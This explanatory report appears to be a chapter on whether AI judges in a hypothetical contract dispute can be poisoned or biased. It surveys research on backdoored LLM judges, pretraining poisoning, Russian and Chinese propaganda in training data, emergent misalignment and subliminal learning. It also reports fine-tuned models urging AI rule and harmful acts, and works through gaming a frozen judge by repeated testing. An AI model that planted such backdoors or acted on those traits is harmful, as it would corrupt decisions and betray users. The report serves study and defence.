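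A backdoor that controls the model's verdict would be much more useful to an attacker. It doesn't have to mention Bexley, because the attacker could teach the model to favour whichever side's document contains the trigger. Tong and colleagues tested nearly this attack on AI judges that grade other models' answers. The attacker trains his own chatbot to put the trigger in every answer, much as a party could put it in every brief. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training examples, with a single rare word as the trigger, tripled the attacker's score. An attacker who could choose which examples to poison and change their grades raised his score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

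These judges learned the backdoor from grading examples during fine-tuning, and 1% of those examples is about a thousand. An outsider posting on the web can't normally reach such data. Tong and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who can add the trigger to examples but can't change the grades. They compare this to web poisoning, and it raised the attacker's score by only 20%. But this attacker was still working with a set of grading examples rather than trillions of words of general text. No published experiment shows pretraining poison making a finished model rule for whoever supplies a trigger. The nearest evidence is the command backdoor, whose trigger worked in 1.8% of single attempts with 0.1% of all the data poisoned. If a verdict backdoor did no better, Bexley would gain €54,000 on average (1.8% of €3 million) and would risk its reputation if Alder found the trigger.

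The attacker who plants the backdoor can expect to gain more than Bexley because he can sell the same trigger to parties in many disputes. His expected gain grows with the number of contracts, as it did with the false rule about power cuts.

### Which uses are exposed

The danger depends on who can put text in front of the model and on what the model is able to do.

| Use | How a planted trigger could get in | What a backdoor could do |
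|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that browses the web | On any page or in any file that the agent opens | Run commands with the agent's permissions |
| Prediction-market judge with web search | On a page about the event | Write gibberish or pick the wrong outcome |
| Alder and Bexley's judge | In either side's written argument | Write gibberish or favour one side |
| Invoice screening, approve or reject | In the invoice | Approve a false invoice |
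| Sorting a company's own records into fixed categories | Through an employee, or in a document that once came from outside | Put a record in the wrong category |

Agents that read untrusted text and can run commands are the most exposed. Thousands of strangers can reach them, they may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker can decide on the harm at the last moment. The command backdoor paper recommends checking an agent's actions before they run, because a backdoored agent has to issue the command whatever the trigger was.

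Limiting the model's output to a few fixed options removes much of this danger. A model that can answer only "approve" or "reject" can't run a script or write gibberish, but an attacker can still make it choose the wrong option. Tong and colleagues' judge models could only grade an answer from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two answers, and the backdoor worked in both formats. Fixed options also make the attack simpler in one respect, because the model no longer has to write a convincing justification for the wrong result.

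Closed inputs (a fixed set of documents that no interested party has written) protect well against planted triggers but don't keep out natural ones. If Alder and Bexley gave the model only the contract and an engineer's report on the power cut, those documents would still contain the companies' names and the standard wording of the clause. An attacker could have chosen any of these as a trigger before January 2025. However, he would have needed a reason to pick a small cold store's name. A backdoor triggered by the standard clause would also activate in every other dispute about that clause, including those where he wanted the opposite result.

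## Do long-running influence campaigns get into models before their uses are decided?

Suppose a warehouse in Crimea burns down in 2027, and the owner's insurance covers only losses in Ukraine. The insurer asks a language model whether the warehouse was in Ukraine. Russia has claimed Crimea since 2014, and state media on both sides have written about it ever since. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) explain in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that Russian media emphasise who controls a territory, while Ukrainian media emphasise who owns it under international law. The journalists had never heard of the insurer or its model, but their articles could still sway the answer.

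An influence campaign is an organised effort to spread a point of view or a falsehood. When it promotes a view on a topic such as Crimea, its organisers don't need to know how anyone will use a language model, because the campaign can affect any later use that involves the topic. A government that publishes for human readers also loses nothing by starting early, because it would have paid for the articles anyway.

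Choosing an older model gives little protection against a long-running campaign. If the campaign began in January 2015 and published at a steady rate, ten years of its text would be online by January 2025. A model with a January 2024 cutoff could still have trained on nine of those years. The earlier cutoff would also exclude a year of everyone else's writing, so the campaign's share of the training data might hardly change. To exclude the campaign completely, the insurer would need a model whose training data ends before the campaign began.

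A campaign's text affects a model's weights only if a crawler saves it, the developer's filters let it through, and its effect survives post-training. A chatbot with live search can also find the text on the web, whatever the model's training cutoff. Much of the public argument about Russian propaganda in chatbots has not separated text used in training from text found through search.

### The Pravda network

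In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering foreign information operations, reported on a group of websites that spread pro-Russian content. Part of this group is now known as the Pravda network. By April 2025 the network had published more than 3.7 million articles, according to *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. About 394,000 of the articles were aimed at France and 258,000 appeared on the main English site. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* links the operation to an IT company in Crimea.

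The network copies all its articles from Russian outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram. It then translates them automatically and posts them on dozens of sites.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* that a pro-Russia network's websites might be intended for machines to read. It pointed out that the sites are hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, yet their operators have taken care to attract search engines. The group coined the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with text to influence language models. It also considered two other motives, which could operate at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that more people come across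 their claims, or to make the claims more believable by having people see them in several places.

The group also cites timing as evidence, since it dates the network to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. But the news site The Decoder describes false stories that the network spread as early as April 2022. If that is right, the operators started before ChatGPT was released and may have thought of influencing chatbots only later.

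People often say the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project got this figure by counting the articles on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours each in early 2025, then scaling up. The figure is probably too low for that period, since the sample missed the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. Others have since repeated 3.6 million as a count for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with DFRLab's total of 3.7 million for the network's whole history.

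### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false stories from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 stories, and the chatbots debunked them in 48% of answers and gave no clear response in 18%.

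Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a month later. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 debunked the claim or warned that it was unverified.

Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Three concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked, and the other five copied obscure claims that appeared only on Pravda sites, often with specific names and places. All 34 citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had encountered data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic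 may find only the propaganda.

They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for scoring some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Their own figures suggest that the choice of prompts doesn't fully explain NewsGuard's higher rate. The five prompts from NewsGuard produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from those 160, the rate would be 13%, well short of NewsGuard's 33%. Five prompts may not represent NewsGuard's whole test, but differences in scoring and in the choice of chatbots probably matter too. Nobody can check the scoring without the prompts and answers.

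Later audits have also produced very different numbers. In July 2026 the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately looked for topics without mainstream coverage.

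| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, most of them on obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, 71% for Mistral Large |

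These percentages depend heavily on which questions were asked, so none of them is an estimate of how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. They are also little evidence of what was in the training data, because the chatbots could search the web. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, the chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in answers to all kinds of prompts. That isn't a good test of influence on the weights, because propaganda in the training data would presumably have most effect on subjects that few other people write about, and live search turns it up on those same subjects. Citations are a poor guide in any case. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, but Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. At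 most four of the 21 relied on a link to a Pravda site. The claims in the rest might have come from other websites or from the weights, or the models might have made them up, and there was no way to tell which from the audit.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's audit of training data, *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), describes a search of Common Crawl for pages from several known propaganda operations. The archive contained 37 articles from the main English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers around two billion pages, so even if one crawl held all 40,000, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

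That is still 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in a study that DFRLab cites. But that backdoor had a rare trigger, whereas a claim about Ukraine has to compete with everything else people write about Ukraine.

DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had learned from propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

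The same test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab takes this as evidence that archived pages don't always end up in a model's training data. Alternatively, Meta may have used some of these pages, but the model saw each of them too few times to recite it.

Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media, failed to get its articles into Common Crawl because its pages load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved the pages without the articles. The operators could presumably fix this once they noticed.

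The audit can't establish whether the Pravda network has influenced any model. Llama's data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and DFRLab found no newer open model that was large enough to test. Reciting an article also doesn't mean a model will present its claims as fact, since a model that can complete the RT piece from its first sentence may still answer correctly when asked whether the laboratories existed. DFRLab's prediction that the 40,000 pages "will almost certainly skew" later models therefore goes beyond its evidence.

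The dates show that an early cutoff can keep a recent campaign out of a model's training data. A model with data up to January 2025, like Alder and Bexley's, could have learned very little from the English Pravda site through Common Crawl. But it could have learned the same claims from RT and TASS, where the network gets its articles.

### Propaganda that passes the filters

Filters that remove junk may not remove propaganda, because professional journalists often write it. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb, an open collection of Common Crawl pages that have passed such filters, for the web addresses of state media. They included government-controlled outlets such as RT and editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries, counting an article again when it appeared in more than one crawl. Russian outlets accounted for 8.3 million of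 the English-language articles.

Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Controlled outlets therefore went from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, a fairly small rise. The jump to 93% came after mid-2024, when independent broadcasters began to block crawlers and their pages fell several-fold. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

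A model with an older cutoff may therefore have an advantage regardless of when anyone decided to use it, because its data would include more reporting from independent broadcasters to balance the controlled outlets.

Government-controlled outlets supply a much larger share of pages in some smaller languages. In the multilingual version of the collection, 17.8% of Uyghur pages come from state media, and 58.5% of those come from controlled outlets, which is roughly one Uyghur page in ten. For Belarusian, it is about one in 21. A buyer who wants a model to judge documents in these languages can't assume that ordinary web text will dilute the propaganda.

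Developers can also filter by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites and filtered Russian-language text more strictly than other text. They argue that Russian law suppresses some opinions, so the Russian web gives a one-sided picture even without deliberate propaganda.

Removing sites doesn't remove copies of their claims elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* found about 900 other websites, including major news outlets, that linked to Pravda articles within a year. In a sample of those citations, just over 80% presented the articles as credible.

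Counts of how much of the Pravda network survives filtering can easily go wrong, because unrelated newspapers share its name. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found about 22,000 documents from Pravda-related sites in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. But the same method found thousands of "Pravda" documents in Common Crawl from 2013, years before the network existed. Two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have ordinary newspapers with Pravda in their names. Brandizzi classified only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

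### Chinese state media and the weights

The best evidence that a government's media can change a model's weights comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six connected studies. The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that closely followed scripts from the central government, and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

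The team first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages from these articles. Of its roughly 189 million documents, more than 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate was between 3% and 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocks official addresses would miss the rest. Twelve percent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, which is also the share of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues attributed to state media by searching for addresses. The two teams used different datasets and definitions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that counting by address can miss most of a government's text.

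Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised the material. When given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it correctly between 3% and almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested cause and effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They gave each version ordinary post-training in English, then asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government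 than the original model's answers almost 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

The other two sets of text also shifted answers in the government's favour, but less strongly. After training on 64,000 documents, the version given scripted news denied that China was an autocracy, while the version given random web pages still called it one. This comparison separates the effect of government scripts from the effect of learning more Chinese.

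The experiment probably exaggerates how much the same articles would affect a commercial model. Llama was trained on them alone at the end of its pretraining, whereas a commercial model would be trained on them mixed in with trillions of other words. The 80% figure measures how often answers moved in the government's favour, not how far.

The team looked for the same influence in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing which language each prompt had been in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. The difference also appeared with questions from real users, and it was stronger in larger models than in smaller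 ones from the same company.

A simpler explanation for this difference is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, with or without government scripts. The last study addresses this by comparing 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. If a country's press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about its government in the country's own language. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference, or the answers were slightly more critical. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that the pattern also holds for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

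A correlation across countries can't rule out other causes, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. But together the studies make a stronger case than anything published about the Pravda network. They include evidence that the text is in training data and that commercial models have memorised it, as well as an experiment in which the text changed a model's answers.

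Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". If so, it isn't data poisoning, because the Chinese government wrote the scripts to influence newspaper readers. The insurer has the same problem whether or not the influence was intended. Checking for attackers wouldn't help, because there may be none. Filtering wouldn't remove all of the influence either, because part of it comes from censorship, which leaves no text to remove.

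### Advertisers and saboteurs

Companies have a reason to influence chatbots that recommend products. The American Sunlight Project describes a growing industry that tries to steer language models, much as an older industry helps websites rank higher in search results. Its clients mostly want customers and have no dispute in mind. But if a pump maker has spent years praising its own pumps online, that praise is already in the training data when a buyer sues over a broken one.

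DFRLab's audit shows that paid text can get into a model's weights. Some of the Glassbridge sites carry press releases for paying clients, and these load without a script. Given a company's name, Llama 3.1 recalled its phone number and web address from one such release. But recalling a company's contact details doesn't mean the model favours the company. In belief-manipulation experiments by Graf and colleagues, post-training removed most of the bias towards a company from the larger models.

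Some activists who object to AI companies using their work publish corrupted text, or show it only to crawlers, hoping to make models worse. They don't care what anyone uses the model for, so a cutoff before the decision date doesn't exclude them. They need a lot of text, because general damage depends on the share of the data they corrupt. Their efforts are also unlikely to favor one side of a dispute, unless the corrupted text happens to concern the subject of the dispute.

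### Which campaigns an early cutoff stops

An early cutoff protects a model against a campaign that somebody starts because of the decision, such as a series of articles about power cuts that Bexley's managers begin after signing the contract. It also protects the model against changes that an existing campaign makes in response to the decision. Campaigns can adapt very quickly. According to the American Sunlight Project, the Pravda network launched a site about Syria shortly after the Assad government fell in December 2024. After a plane crash in Washington on 29 January 2025, 20 of 100 articles that the group sampled from the network's American site the next day were about it. If the operators heard about a case before an AI judge, they could probably publish hundreds of articles on it within days. A frozen model without live search would be safe from those articles, but not from what the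 network had published before the cutoff.

For that older material, the buyer has to compare the cutoff with the date the campaign began, not the decision date. A model with a 2022 cutoff would be free of a campaign that started in 2023, even if nobody had thought about AI judges in either year.

To avoid the campaign Russia has run about Crimea since annexing it, the insurer would need a model whose training data ended before 2014, but that model wouldn't know about the annexation.

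## Can a bias stay hidden until a model is put to a new use?

An insurer worried about propaganda on Crimea can test for it by asking the model about Crimea or searching an open training dataset for articles on it. Neither check works if training on one subject changes a model's answers on another. The text responsible then looks irrelevant, and ordinary tests may find nothing until somebody puts the model to a new use. A training cutoff before the deployment decision doesn't rule out such a hidden bias, because whoever wrote the text needn't have had that use in mind.

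### How insecure code led to hostile answers

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AIs should rule the world and recommended muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with their husband.

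Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow task made the model behave badly on subjects unrelated to it. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while without fine-tuning it almost never did. The lower figure is the better guide because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the original team picked the selected questions afterwards for their interesting answers.

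The broad effect seems to depend more on what the code implied about its author than on the code itself. It largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on code that a malicious programmer might write strengthens the malicious ones. An experiment in the same paper supports this. Removing a "persona" pattern from the model's internal numbers throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

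Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so in five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Bad advice seems to affect smaller models more easily than bad code does. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' test answers were misaligned.

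An outsider who can only post on the web may struggle to use this. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned personas, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. By contrast, the command backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* worked best when planted with ordinary prose, so the best format may depend on the stage of training and the behaviour.

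*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The text was about the same kind of behaviour that it changed, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining on one subject can distort judgments on another.

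Whether a bias spreads to a new use may depend more on the kind of task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one of 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new subject than to a new task on the same subject. If judging works the same way, a model that judges cold-storage disputes is at greater risk from corrupt examples of judging football than from corrupt summaries of storage law. Searching the training data for "cold storage" would not find the football examples.

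Askin and colleagues also pretrained a small model on an artificial language. When its pretraining data contained more misaligned examples, later misaligned fine-tuning on a hard task made misalignment spread further. Old data could therefore leave a weakness that has no effect until a customer fine-tunes the model.

### Tests without the right cue

Developers mix any bad data with far more good data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can hide the effect of the bad data without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were safe recipes without fish. They then asked the model each standard question in two versions, one of which mentioned fish or the sea. The table gives the results for three of the eight questions.

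| Question | Misaligned answers, plain version | Misaligned answers, fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The safe recipes probably taught the model to behave badly only when the topic was fish, much as clean lists of numbers helped Clarke and colleagues' model link German to a name. The subject of the bad data became a trigger without anyone having to design one.

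A second experiment mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the plain questions. When the instructions asked for answers formatted like code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations didn't remove the effect. Code presented as teaching material, which had seemed harmless in the original study, also made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

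Alder's ruined shipment was frozen seafood. If the companies' model had been trained in this way, it would pass a general safety test, and the dispute might be the first prompt to mention seafood. However, the models in these experiments misbehaved by giving harmful advice, which wouldn't favour Bexley over Alder.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Unlike emergent misalignment, which starts with bad data, subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data in which a reader would find nothing wrong. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the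 same way, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also passed through mathematical reasoning that the team had filtered for correct, harmless answers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to them. Let *J* be the matrix that records how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student trains to shrink the squared difference, its first step is

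*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where *η* is the size of the step. The product of this step with the teacher's own change is

Δ · *s* = *η* ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

It can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models start from different weights, Δ isn't a change to the student's weights, so the argument fails.

The theorem covers one small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. Feng and colleagues also produced the effect without very small adapters, by penalising large changes to the weights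 or by adding more unique examples, although Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was a quirk of adapters. A consultant who fine-tunes a judge with a small adapter to change it as little as possible may therefore make this kind of transfer more likely.

Nief and colleagues also found that a hidden bias can depend on the system prompt. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with that prompt, the fine-tuned model named the wolf 50.4% of the time. With no system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. A buyer who tests the model under one system prompt and uses it under another could miss the preference.

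In later experiments, students picked up more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teachers' number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. The teachers' rate for female names was 95.5%, and individual students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. A student trained on the text alone needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many, to reach 8.5%.

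Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, came closer to biasing a judgment. Their teacher models wrote stories and code under instructions that stated a stereotype as fact, and filters removed every text that mentioned the stereotyped group. The team then asked the student models questions that the evidence provided couldn't settle, such as who had probably planted a bomb. The bias score multiplies how strongly a model's answers follow the stereotype by how often it fails to answer "unknown", and normally runs up to 100. Training on the stories raised it by an average of 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. These figures use the highest scores at any stage of training, so they overstate what a buyer would typically get.

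Rewriting the data may not remove the signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for an animal paraphrased ordinary text, and the student model's preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Someone could also plant a trait without writing anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers to make a model trained on them more sycophantic, and the effect carried over to other models. Someone inspecting the selected pairs would find only genuine ones, because the manipulation lies in which pairs were left out.

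These methods mostly suit someone who supplies post-training data, rather than a stranger on the web. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fine-tuning attack that worked across model families. Its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, so dilution should protect pretraining against this attack better than it did against the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues.

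A developer could still pass on a bias by accident if it trains a model on synthetic text from an earlier one, as OpenAI does, even if the text looks clean. The theorem suggests that the risk is greatest when both models share the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, training one company's model on output from another's did not improve its letter counting, though the same method had raised accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8% when the same model was used for both roles.

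### A response that no training text contains

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that training data can plant a backdoor in a model without containing either the attacker's trigger or the behaviour he wants. Searching the dataset for the two together, which is the natural way to look for a backdoor, would therefore not find it. The paper's purpose was defensive. A dataset's owner who wants to prove that somebody trained a model on it can use the method to plant a secret prompt and a secret response in the model.

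Training on any text shifts a model's weights in some direction. The team used an existing model to find other text that shifts them in nearly the same direction as the secret would, then scattered that text through the pretraining data of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, and scores on standard tests hardly changed.

To check for the secret, the owner enters the prompt and counts how many tokens of the response are among the model's 20 likeliest predictions. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that never trained on the data has a chance of 20/49,136, or about 0.04%, of getting each one right by luck. For a five-token response, the chance of getting all five is

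(20/49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷.

With four secrets of this length, the largest model did so well that the odds of a coincidence were about one in 10⁵⁵.

This shows that a model can learn something from a pretraining dataset even if searching the dataset for it would find nothing. It still isn't close to a practical attack on a judge. The poisoned text was gibberish, and a standard quality filter rejected all of it. The team assumed that the owner knows how the model splits text into tokens, and didn't test whether the secret survives post-training. A random response to a random prompt is also far simpler than a legal opinion, and the owner has to choose both the prompt and the response before training begins.

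### From a planted belief to a decision

Even when an attacker plants a belief, its effect on decisions can be small. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France." When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. They then used the models in a game that had never appeared in the models' training. A player with a fixed rule had to pick the capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities. The player picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

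The false statements also changed decisions about facts the model still answered correctly. In a run with half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 facts, so a tester who asked about those 15 directly would have found no problem. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

Another test used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. It did so even when it left out the false number, so a fact-checker checking only for the number would have missed those answers.

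Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can use any of these effects to steer a chosen judgment in a use he didn't foresee. Emergent misalignment reaches unforeseen subjects, but it produces general malice rather than rulings in favour of warehouses. Subliminal learning can pass on a chosen trait, but the researchers in these experiments knew which trait they wanted to pass on and tested for it. Cho and colleagues planted a stereotype about a group and measured judgments about that group. To help Bexley in this way, an attacker would still need to guess, before the weights were frozen, that a bias towards warehouses or debtors would later be useful.

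### Questioning a frozen model

A bias can help Bexley even if nobody planted it. Every model tends to favor one side on close questions, and some flaws appear only in particular uses. In Tian and Rizoiu's control runs, for example, Llama and Gemma models trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but failed most of the decisions they had to write out.

Freezing the weights protects the model from later poisoning, but it also makes such biases easier to exploit, because both companies can question an unchanging model as often as they like. They could test the same case on it 2,000 times before the hearing, while lawyers preparing for a human judge can study her past rulings but can't test their case on her.

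Suppose that Bexley's lawyers write 20 versions of their argument, all of them accurate, and run each one 100 times against their best guess at Alder's argument. The case is close, so the model rules for Bexley half the time on average, but the rate varies between versions with a standard deviation *σ* of five percentage points. A hundred runs also measure each rate with an error *e* of about five points, so the version that scores best may just have been lucky. If the differences and the errors both follow a normal distribution, picking the top scorer raises Bexley's chance of winning by an average of

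1.87 × *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *e*²) ≈ 6.6 points.

The factor 1.87 is how far the highest of 20 random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. In a €3 million dispute, a gain of 6.6 points is worth about €198,000, while the tests cost only €2,000 even at €1 a run. With 1,000 runs per version, the gain rises to 8.9 points. These figures are invented. If the evidence is so clear that the model always rules for Alder, changing the wording won't help.

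Bexley could also test how the model weighs evidence. It might find that the model gives great weight to an engineer's report and little to maintenance records, and spend its money on the report. If the contract lets each side choose its language, Bexley could test different languages too. A model's answers can depend on the language of the question, as they did in Waight and colleagues' study.

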